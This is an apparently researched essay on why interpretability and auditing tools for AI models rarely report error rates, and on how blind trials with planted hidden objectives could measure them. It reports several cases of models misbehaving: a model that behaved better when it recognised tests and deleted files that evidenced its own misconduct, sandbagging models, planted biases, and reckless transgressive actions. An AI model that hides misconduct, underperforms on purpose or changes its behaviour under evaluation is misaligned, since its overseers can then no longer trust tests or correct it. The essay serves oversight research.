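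High figures for the other kinds of coverage don't fill this gap, partly because researchers usually calculate them on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) argued that the choice of prompts is crucial because interpretability is supposed to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters called for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, patterns new to the model, and odd tokens that make models behave strangely. An auditor would particularly want figures for those inputs, but an average over ordinary text includes very few of them.

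A fault can also consist entirely of parts that researchers have labelled correctly. One of the *AuditBench* models gives only positive feedback to people who seem to work at Anthropic. Suppose an auditor had identified one neuron for "this person works at Anthropic" and another for "praise the work". Neither label would be alarming, since a normal model needs both concepts. The fault is in the connection between them, and 3.3 million poles form more than five trillion possible pairs.

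### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input in its scope, including inputs nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how an explanation of a network could help prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. Most of their analysis concerned lists of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each network had a single attention layer with one attention head (the unit that controls which tokens the network draws on) and no other layers of neurons.

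There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them and count the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy, about 99.9% on average. This requires no understanding of the network, but it becomes impossible for larger ones. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts of just four tokens.

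The researchers found that the attention head draws mainly on the largest number and copies it to the output. Using this explanation, they could group the lists by largest number, last number (the position from which the head attends) and strongest competitor, then check only the worst case in each group. If the network gets that case right, it gets the whole group right, and all the group's lists count as correct in the proof. Otherwise, none of them do. This takes at most a few hundred thousand checks instead of 16.8 million, and the researchers could still prove accuracies of 95% or more.

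Replacing the network's weight matrices with simpler patterns shortened the proofs further, but it lowered the proved bound on accuracy to a little over 80%, and to about 30% for some of the shortest proofs. The networks themselves were as accurate as before. Across 102 proof strategies, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a tighter bound, so the bound is also a test of the explanation.

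The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A simple pattern never matches a matrix exactly, and the small differences have no structure that would let a proof treat them together. Suppose a proof leaves out 32 of these differences, each of which could shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If they are independent, their total effect will typically be less than 0.6 because they mostly cancel. But the proof has to allow for a total of 3.2, in case they all shift the score in the same direction. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound.

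These proofs bound a network's average accuracy over every possible list. Sampling can give a good estimate of that average with less computation. If a network made no errors on 3,000 random lists, we could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. A proof is more useful for faults too rare to sample, but a bound on the average doesn't rule those out either. A network with a proved accuracy of 99.9% could still fail on nearly 17,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and we couldn't tell from the bound alone which ones or how badly.

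### Certifying a circuit against changes in the dataset

Circuit searches often return a different circuit when a researcher changes a few prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this instability with a different kind of guarantee. Its method certifies that certain components would stay in the circuit, or out of it, after any combination of up to r edits to the dataset, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one example.

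The method works with any circuit search. It makes 1,000 smaller datasets by randomly deleting examples, usually with a 60% probability for each example in the image experiments. It runs the search on each dataset and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if it can establish with 99.9% confidence that the component would appear in more than 95% of such runs. Considered alone, a component needs to appear in roughly 970 of the 1,000 runs to qualify. The method certifies a component as not part of the circuit if it is absent equally often. It makes no decision about the remaining components and leaves them out.

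The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose somebody replaces one example. In 60% of the random deletions, that example disappears anyway, and the search sees the same data as before. The edit can therefore change the outcome of at most 40% of runs, so a component that appeared in 95% of them will still appear in at least 55%, a majority. With r edits and a deletion probability p, all the edited examples disappear together with probability pʳ. If τ is the required share of runs, a majority survives as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. The largest number of edits that the certificate covers is therefore:

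r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

By the same argument, if a researcher repeated the whole procedure on the edited data, a component could drop from 95% to 55% and no longer meet the 95% threshold. It is safest to read the guarantee as describing the majority result across runs.

Covering more edits means deleting more of the data. With τ at 95% and 1,000 examples, the formula gives:

| Chance of deleting each example | Examples remaining, on average | Edits covered |
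|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 |
| 95% | 50 | 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 59 |

Anani and colleagues certify at most 59 edits, and their standard setting for images covers one. A certificate for one edit doesn't apply to the bootstrap resampling that Méloux and colleagues used to measure instability, because a bootstrap sample of 100 prompts leaves out about 37 of the originals. Deleting much of a small dataset also makes the search worse.

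Because the method stores and reuses most of its calculations, 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one. Its circuits are also smaller than those from the ordinary search. For the year task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 1% of the network's edges, or about 325, while the ordinary search needed 4%.

The image results are harder to interpret. Anani and colleagues built a circuit within the image classifier ResNet-101 for each of 100 kinds of object and tested it only on pictures of that object. The certified circuits were right 95% of the time, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network. On a set of unusually difficult pictures, the certified circuits scored 94% and the whole network scored 7%.

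Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certification removes misleading components, such as neurons that respond to wrists in a circuit for digital watches. But a circuit that is right when the network is wrong does not reproduce the network's behavior. The test also does not measure false alarms. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on pictures of crocodiles, just as an inspector who reported a crack in every hole would find every cracked hole.

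The certificate covers neither problem, because it concerns only how the search responds to edits. If a search makes the same mistake on nearly every subset of the data, the method will certify that mistake.

### Certifying a fixed circuit against small changes in the input

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead keep the circuit fixed and ask whether it agrees with the whole network when the input changes slightly. For an image, that could mean every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. There are too many such pictures to test one by one, so the researchers use a verifier, a program that either proves that the circuit and the network stay close for all of them or finds a picture for which they don't.

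This is closer to what people usually want to claim about a circuit, that it behaves like the model. But its scope is narrow, since a proof about pictures close to one stop sign doesn't cover a stop sign photographed from another angle. Anani and colleagues note that exact verifiers also restrict the method to small networks and simple image collections, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. Their own method runs on larger networks, but they haven't tested it on any language model larger than GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019.

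No published guarantee appears to bound the chance that a frontier model, one of the most capable now in use, has an undiscovered harmful behaviour. The size of such models is one obstacle. Another is that nobody has defined sabotage or deception exactly enough for a proof to rule them out, however well researchers understand the network. Gross and colleagues could prove something about every list because "the largest number" has an exact definition that a computer can check.

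## Published safety assessments: how findings are used and why error rates are rare

AI companies release frontier models without proof that the models are free of harmful behaviour, so they have to judge the risk from the available evidence. They publish much of this evidence in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Since September 2025, Anthropic's cards have included evidence from inside its models. Much of this evidence concerns the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use.

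### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less suspicious

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to use interpretability. During training, the model had become more likely to write that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely misbehave after writing this. Setting those transcripts aside and judging the model on the rest wouldn't work if the model also noticed tests without mentioning them.

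Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the finished one. In scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features with the largest increases in activity were related to fake or fictional content. One of them was active on false statements and made-up terms.

To find out whether such features affect behaviour, the researchers chose ten related to fiction or testing. They also made four patterns by subtracting the activations for one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from those for its opposite. They then suppressed each of the fourteen in turn while the model worked through 100 tempting scenarios.

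Normally, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80 of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the fourteen made it mention a test less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most eight or nine scenarios out of 100. In one scenario, it deleted files that were evidence of its own misconduct.

Any strong interference with a network might make it behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features. Suppressing these features reduced the written suspicion by less and caused no misconduct. This is a good control, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of all features caused misconduct when suppressed, ten random ones would include none of them about 6% of the time. The control is also less informative about the four patterns made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers matched the random features' strength only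 to that of the ten chosen features.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, its predecessor, misbehaved in about 11 of the 100 scenarios with nothing suppressed. The difference between nine and 11 could easily be chance. Scenarios about sabotaging research are better evidence. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in no more than a few out of 50, even with its suspicion suppressed. In scenarios about financial crime, suppression caused no misconduct.

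The researchers also tested whether the features' activity, without intervention, predicted which runs would go wrong. In an earlier version of the model, it did so only slightly better than chance.

This finding was a warning that Anthropic's behavioural tests might underestimate the risk. The same study also found, reassuringly, that none of the features that stood out in the comparison concerned deception or secrecy. Anthropic mentioned this when it reported no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, but added that the experiments were "far from airtight".

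The comparison could have missed deception in several ways. A feature that was already active in the early version wouldn't have appeared as a change, and the autoencoder might not have learned the relevant feature or might have been trained on the wrong layer. The random features let the researchers check for false alarms in the suppression experiment. To check for misses, they could have planted deception in a version of the model and tested whether the comparison exposed it.

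### Counting suspicion in later models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder on 16 evaluations to look for signs that the model suspected a test without writing so. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the measured rate of this suspicion exceeded 5% on ten evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The false alarm rate on ordinary coding was 4%, but the sample of 50 transcripts was too small to rule out 12%. An evaluation with a measured rate of 6% may therefore be no different from ordinary coding.

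The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more detailed figures. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest, Anthropic classified each of the model's turns in its main behavioural tests by what the model wrote and what its activations suggested. The activations were unclear in 9.4% of turns. The rest divide as follows:

| | Model wrote that it suspected a test | Model did not write it |
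|---|---|---|
| Activations suggested suspicion | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Activations did not suggest suspicion | 0.8% | 83.0% |

The left-hand column gives something close to a miss rate, because the model's own words partly show which suspicions the method should have found. The model wrote about a suspicion in 1.1% of turns, but the activations suggested one in only 0.3%, so the method missed about 73% of the written suspicions.

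The true rate at which the model suspected a test could be much higher or much lower than the 6.8% in the top row. If the method missed the same share of unwritten suspicions and never raised a false alarm, the model suspected a test in about a quarter of turns. But if the method raised false alarms on 4% of the turns where the model did not suspect a test, more than half of that 6.8% would be false alarms.

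This uncertainty matters because Anthropic relied on the measurement. The method found signs of private suspicion in about 29% of transcripts, which Anthropic considered low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

Anthropic measured whether suspicion influenced what Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score from 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the suspicion isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the suspicion to a specific choice.

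Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the 43% figure. If the judge wrongly gives high scores to a fixed share of innocent transcripts, all four figures will be too high, but their order will usually stay the same. The order could still be wrong if the tools work better on the newest model.

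cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The 43% could describe a model that behaves much better when it suspects a test, or one that merely words its refusals differently. Only the former would make the test results misleading. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic did address the question, reporting that awareness of tests had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

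### Why the numbers are missing

The most obvious reason for the missing error rates is that nobody has a complete list of a model's natural faults to check findings against. Anthropic can't calculate what share of Sonnet 4.5's deceptive tendencies its comparison missed, because it doesn't know whether there were any. This is a good explanation for the lack of a miss rate on natural faults, but not for why developers so rarely give any error figure. They can estimate false alarms on ordinary conversations, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, and measure misses on planted behaviours.

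Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one finding. For Mythos Preview, the method found suspicion in 6.8% of turns and 29% of transcripts. Both figures could describe the same behaviour, since five independent turns at 6.8% each would show suspicion at least once about 30% of the time. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 measures something different because it includes only suspicion that influenced a choice.

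Counting is even harder with older tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that their outputs "don't speak for themselves". If a researcher looks through 200 features and reports one that seems suspicious, it isn't clear whether to count one finding or 200. But the lack of an agreed unit mainly prevents people from comparing error rates between studies. A developer can still choose a unit and measure an error rate, as crack inspectors did.

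The lack of a defined population is a weaker explanation for why error rates are rare. A system card usually concerns one model, and an investigation may concern a single event. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its time investigating incidents such as cyber exploits against real systems, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A single incident, like a single bolt hole, has no error rate. But the method used to investigate it can have one, if the cases used to measure that rate resemble the incident.

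There is better evidence that tools change too quickly for anyone to test them thoroughly. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had to train a new autoencoder on that model. In 2026, it introduced the Jacobian lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into the concepts they represent. By October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* already described a replacement that filters out misleading words and gives little weight to activations that produce poor readings. An error rate for the original lens wouldn't apply to the new one.

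Models change just as quickly. Anthropic published cards for successive versions of Mythos in April, June, September and November 2026, so a three-month trial on one version might finish after the next version came out. But the company reported scores for four models on the same scale in its Mythos 5.2 assessment, so the scoring system is probably stable enough for a trial.

Time and money only partly explain why published safety assessments rarely report error rates. *AuditBench* used an AI agent to run 896 investigations for each tool. In Anthropic's saboteur audit, one researcher reviewed five models in two hours, so reviewing 29 saboteurs and 29 benign models at the same pace would take about three working days. Training that many saboteurs from a frontier model would cost much more, but a company that can afford to build the model can probably afford to train them.

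Researchers also tend to publish their most striking cases. The published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku all came from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked. Anthropic asks readers to treat its *Circuits Updates* like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, which is sensible for sharing ideas early but doesn't produce error rates. System cards are less selective. The Sonnet 4.5 card includes the financial crime scenarios in which suppression had no effect, and it describes the weak predictions as weak.

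Developers may also leave out error rates because their decisions don't depend on them. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is still low for the November model, but he calls such ratings "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, usually a good one.

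An aircraft engineer can't report a valid margin without a supported strength value. An AI developer can still rate a risk "low" without reporting a miss rate, because no formula derives that rating from the evidence. This difference seems at least as important as the technical obstacles, since it would explain why developers often leave out even figures they could easily measure.

### Does a finding need an error rate of its own?

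One view is that interpretability findings need no error rate of their own because they only suggest hypotheses, which other tests then confirm or reject. When Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered some people in Russian, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to malformed training data. Anyone with access to the data could check that explanation. A tool that gave nine false leads for each true one would have wasted some of the researchers' time, but it would not necessarily have misled them about the cause.

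Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, holds a similar view. He argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with colleagues, proposes measuring progress by empirical feedback. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named the Sonnet 4.5 study as one of the cases that influenced him. The suppression experiment suits his approach because it tested a hypothesis about features by changing what the model did. He wants researchers to measure whether a method helps with a task, which can be easier than measuring how often its descriptions are true.

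Sharkey and colleagues also treat explanations as hypotheses but put more emphasis on validating them. They warn that interpretability researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions. To validate an explanation, researchers can, for example, use it to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, or test the method that produced it on a network whose workings they already know.

That is especially risky when no outside test can show whether a finding is correct. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it knows at the time that these actions are transgressive. An observer can confirm that the model deleted a file it shouldn't have, but not that it knew this was wrong. Outside checks may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos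 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text to compare with the activations.

The hypothesis view also does not address misses. If a tool finds nothing, researchers have no lead to follow up and may stop looking.

This is the best argument for the stricter view that any finding used to support a safety claim needs an error rate, above all a finding that something is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a search raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. The value of a search that finds nothing then depends almost entirely on its detection rate:

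| Chance that the search detects a hidden objective | Chance that the model has one after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

With a detection rate of 20%, a search that finds nothing barely lowers the estimated risk. If nobody knows the detection rate, the remaining risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10%, and "we found no evidence" doesn't narrow that range.

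Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal in 2025 that implies something close to this stricter standard. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Checking whether it has succeeded requires an agreed set of problems and a measurement of how many the methods miss. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic urgently needed to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring a model's activations. *Technical primer* (2026), published that month by the UK's AI Security Institute, described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

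Requiring a measured error rate for every finding would do some harm. If Anthropic had left its warning about Sonnet 4.5 out of the system card until it had measured an error rate, readers would have had less reason to doubt the model's good test results. A false warning usually leads to extra testing, while false reassurance may lead to the release of a dangerous model, so it makes sense to demand more evidence for reassurance than for a warning.

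Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, starts from the problem that many questions about models are too vague to have an error rate. Steinhardt, of the research organisation Transluce, proposes training an AI assistant to answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The assistant would help people turn the question into a testable criterion, then produce data that meet it, in a way that gives people good reason to trust the result.

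Nobody can say what counts as a miss until somebody chooses a criterion. "Does the model suspect a test?" could mean that the model writes that it does, that its activations suggest it, or that suppressing certain features changes its behaviour. For Mythos Preview, the share of turns counted as showing suspicion was 1.1% by what the model wrote and 6.8% by its activations. The problem is worse when the evidence fits several explanations equally well, because there may be no single right answer for a method to miss.

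A testable question can be much narrower than the one people care about. For example, researchers could define a hidden objective as one that a model pursues in at least one of 1,000 sampled conversations but denies when asked about it. They could count the objectives that meet this definition, but it would exclude one that the model pursues only with the staff of one company if none of the sampled conversations involved those staff.

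In the Sonnet 4.5 study, Anthropic addressed its question about suspicion by counting misconduct in 100 scenarios, with and without certain features suppressed. Another laboratory with access to the model could repeat the count and get a different answer. The claim about deception had no comparable test. Anthropic didn't specify which features would count as signs of deception or how much their activity would have to change, so it isn't clear what result would have shown the claim was wrong.

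## What a trial of an interpretability tool would need

A developer could measure how often a tool misses hidden objectives by running a trial like those for crack inspectors. Researchers would plant objectives in some models, leave others clean, and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. Existing trials have done parts of this. *AuditBench* had 56 models with planted behaviours but no clean ones. Anthropic's saboteur audit included clean models but covered only five models in total.

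### Deciding what counts as a detection

The organisers must first decide what an auditor has to report. In *AuditBench*, the agent made ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Under a stricter rule, the auditor would report the probability that the model has a hidden objective and, if that probability is above a set threshold, give one description of the objective. A wrong description would count as a miss.

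Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set thresholds like this for a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which did worse on tests than they could (sandbagging). To win, a second team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every benign model, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear. An answer of 70% was wrong for either kind of model, so the rules discouraged hedging.

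An AI judge usually decides whether a description matches the planted objective, and the judge may be too lenient. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often matches occur by chance. It did this by having output from models with one planted behaviour judged against the description of a different behaviour.

The organisers also have to decide what counts as one trial. An auditor may ask a model a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a proposal for statistical standards in safety testing, counts this as one trial because the questions are not independent. For a claim about hidden objectives, one trial is one complete audit of one model.

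### Planting faults of different sizes

Inspectors grade cracks by length. The nearest equivalent for a planted behaviour is its expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which the model shows it. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at nearly the same rate.

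Expression rate was only a rough guide to whether a tool would find a behaviour, just as a crack's length is only a rough guide to whether an inspection will find it. At similar rates, activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A trial should therefore use several training methods at each expression rate. Szablewski and colleagues did not vary the rate for any one quirk, so they couldn't measure how detection changes with the rate.

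Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe a technique that could produce a range of sizes. They trained models to give biased medical answers, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, then blended each trained model's weights with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below the researchers' minimum rate only at q = 0.6 or less. Organisers could lower q in steps and measure the expression rate at each step. They would still need to train many models, because blends of one model are too closely related to count as independent cases.

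*Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) recommends that about half of the flaws fall in the size range where inspectors find some and miss others. Its example has 60 flaws, four at each of 15 sizes. An equivalent trial of an interpretability tool would use 60 models, with four different objectives at each of 15 expression rates. The organisers would fit a detection curve to the hits and misses. They might find, for example, that the tool detects half of the objectives that appear on 10% of relevant prompts and 90% of those that appear on 60%.

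The guidebook also warns that if flaws differ in two ways, the organisers must vary the two independently to tell which one made a flaw hard to find. Hidden objectives differ in how often their trigger comes up and how often the model responds to it (the expression rate). A model that always favours one company's staff has a high expression rate but a rare trigger.

The size of a flaw is a less useful guide to its danger in a model than in an airliner part. A longer crack in a given place is closer to breaking the part, but an objective that appears once in a million conversations could do more harm than one that appears often. A tool could therefore have a good detection curve overall and still miss the most harmful objectives.

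### Clean models that look suspicious

Taylor and colleagues gave an auditing team five models, three of them benign, and the team accused all three of sandbagging. It also missed one of the two real sandbaggers, so it classified only one model correctly. The team that trained the models had given the benign ones odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which misled the auditors and caused their deception probes to give wrong results. When the auditors could later train the models as well, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

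Clean models also need about as much extra training as the faulty ones, on harmless material. If the organisers used the original models unchanged, a tool could get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning. The random networks that Méloux and colleagues used take less work to make, but they are far too easy to be the only clean cases.

The choice of clean cases can change the false alarm rate severalfold. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of a harder harmless set. If 2% of runs were attacks, about 12% of its alerts would be correct at the first false alarm rate and 4% at the second. Trial organisers should therefore report false alarm rates separately for ordinary and suspicious-looking clean models.

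### Blind auditors and a frozen tool

The organisers can choose the auditors, disguise the models and randomise their order, as in a crack inspection trial. They should also keep the number of faulty models secret and, as Parker and colleagues recommend for inspections, have an independent monitor present. If an AI agent does the audits, the result may not apply to a different agent.

Developers need models to tune their tools on, and they should exclude those models from the trial. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for tuning, but their published averages appear to include all 56. One of the 12 was the model that is sceptical of AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder raised the agent's score on that model from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, so part of that improvement may come from tuning.

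*SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit changes that researchers make to a model's activations, shows how much tuning can affect a result. Its first detection rule found 6 of 18 planted cases, and a revised rule found all 18. If the cases had been new, that result would have shown with 95% confidence that the rule catches at least 84% of such cases. It is much weaker evidence because the researchers had revised the rule in response to those same cases. The study's record lists both results.

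The organisers can prevent such problems by publishing the tool's settings, the threshold and the scoring rule before the trial starts. *CleanScore* (2026) did this for a related audit, which checks whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. It registered a plan for 800 questions and 900 control problems, and recorded digital fingerprints of the test material so that nobody could change it unnoticed. That audit has not yet been run. *CleanScore* does report smaller experiments, in which models were deliberately trained on leaked questions to measure how much the method misses.

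### How many models

The smallest samples come from the same arithmetic as the strength values and crack inspections:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Models needed with no errors | Models needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| The tool detects at least 90% of faults | 29 faulty | 46 faulty |
| False alarm rate below 10% | 29 clean | 46 clean |
| False alarm rate below 5% | 59 clean | 93 clean |
| False alarm rate below 1% | 299 clean | 473 clean |

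A tool can therefore support a claim of 90% detection by finding 29 objectives out of 29, or 45 out of 46. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* stresses that the cases must be independent and of one type and size, so that the chance of detection is the same each time. Hidden objectives can't fully meet that condition, because even those with equal expression rates differ in how easy they are to find. But if the organisers drew 29 objectives at random from a longer list, a perfect score would support a claim about the average detection rate for that list. *AuditBench* has only 14 behaviours, about half the number needed.

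No current tool seems close to passing. The best one in *AuditBench* succeeded 58% of the time, and a tool with that detection rate would find 29 out of 29 objectives about once in seven million attempts. For now, it makes more sense to estimate the detection rate. If a tool found 35 objectives out of 60, the organisers could say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least about 47%.

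Making several claims at once takes larger samples. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the claims. To claim 90% detection separately for four kinds of objective, with 95% confidence that all four claims are true, the organisers would need the tool to detect the objective in all 42 of 42 faulty models of each kind. That requires 168 faulty models in total, compared with 116 if each claim were allowed its own 5% chance of error.

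The amount of work depends mostly on who does the audits. In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, the auditors had 160 working hours for five models, or 32 hours each. At that pace, one person would need more than five years to audit 29 faulty and 299 clean models. In Anthropic's saboteur audit, a researcher helped by an AI agent took 24 minutes per model, which would reduce the total to about 130 hours. Somebody would also have to train the models. That is practical for small models, of which Wang and colleagues ended up with 163 suitable ones, but training hundreds of versions of a frontier model would cost far more.

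### Why repeated audits add so little

*AuditBench* ran 896 audits with each tool, 16 on each of 56 models. Audits of the same model tend to succeed or fail together. With chat alone, for example, 15 of the 16 audits of one model missed its scepticism about AI regulation. The 896 audits therefore provide less evidence than 896 independent audits would.

Kaur recommends a standard correction for such groups:

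effective sample size = number of audits ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of audits per model, and ρ is the correlation between audits of the same model, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. If ρ is 0.5, which is assumed, not measured, the divisor is 1 + 15 × 0.5, or 8.5. The 896 audits then give about as much information as 105 independent ones.

Doubling the number of audits per model would raise that figure from 105 to only 109, while doubling the number of models would raise it to 211. The true figure could be much lower than 105, because four of the models share each behaviour. If all 64 audits of one behaviour had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the 896 audits would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones. Kaur warns that the corrected number is only an approximation, and recommends calculating confidence limits with a statistical model of the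 grouping instead.

Published safety tests often leave out the figures needed for this correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 said the model gave a response judged harmful on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both exact counts for a harm rate, and none that gave the correlation.

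Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the unit of trial, the exact counts, the correlation, the detection rate on a model known to have the fault, and the false alarm rate. Kaur's calculations cover benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, leaving interpretability findings for later work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors state an assurance level, meaning how much confidence people can reasonably place in an audit's conclusions. This level depends partly on the audit's scope, access and methods, so it is a broader judgement than a measured detection rate.

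### What the rates would buy

Suppose that 5% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective, and that a tool detects 40% of these objectives and raises false alarms on 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a hidden objective, and the tool misses 30 of them. It correctly clears 855 of the 950 clean models. So 30 of the 885 models that pass have a hidden objective, which means that passing the audit lowers a model's risk only from 5% to 3.4%.

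With 90% detection, the tool would miss only five objectives, and the remaining risk would be 5 out of 860, or 0.6%. The table shows how these results change with the initial risk:

| Chance of an objective before the audit | After a clean audit, 40% detection | After a clean audit, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 2.7% |

The false alarm rate has little effect on these figures. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would lower the 0.6% only to 0.5%. It matters much more when the tool raises an alarm. With 90% detection and a 5% initial risk, 32% of flagged models would have an objective at a 10% false alarm rate, and 83% at a 1% rate. A developer who mainly wants to know how far to trust a clean audit could therefore use 29 clean models instead of 299, as long as it can investigate the extra alarms.

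The initial 5% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tests detectors for hidden intentions with half of the cases faulty, then recalculates the results for lower rates because such intentions are probably rare in real use. The real rate depends on where people use the model, and a trial can't supply it because its organisers choose how many faulty models to include.

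Auditors can publish how much a clean result lowers the odds that a model has a hidden objective. If a tool detects 90% of hidden objectives and falsely flags 10% of models without one, a clean result divides the odds by nine, whatever they were before. With the same false alarm rate, a tool that detects only 40% divides them by 1.5, as does a tool that detects 90% but falsely flags 85% of models without a hidden objective.

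Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under Kaur's decision rule, if releasing a faulty model is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, a developer should release only when the odds of a fault are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability just under 1%. If the probability of a fault is 5% before the audit, a clean result would meet that standard if the audit detects 90% of faults, but not if it detects 40%. If the probability is 20% before the audit, a clean result from either audit would fall short.

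A measured detection rate could also replace an assumption in some safety estimates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how common any undiscovered kind of misbehaviour could be, with a 5% chance of error. The calculation assumes the researchers will find every kind that appears at least ten times in their sample. If they found only 90% of such kinds, the chance of missing any particular one would be 10%, twice the error allowed for the whole calculation.

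### Whether a margin could follow

Engineers can multiply the load on a fitting by 1.5 because load is a quantity. A developer can't do the same with the claim "This model has no hidden objective", which is either true or false, but can still be cautious in other ways.

The organisers can lower the alarm threshold to reduce misses if they accept more false alarms. They then have to measure the detection curve and false alarm rate again at the new threshold.

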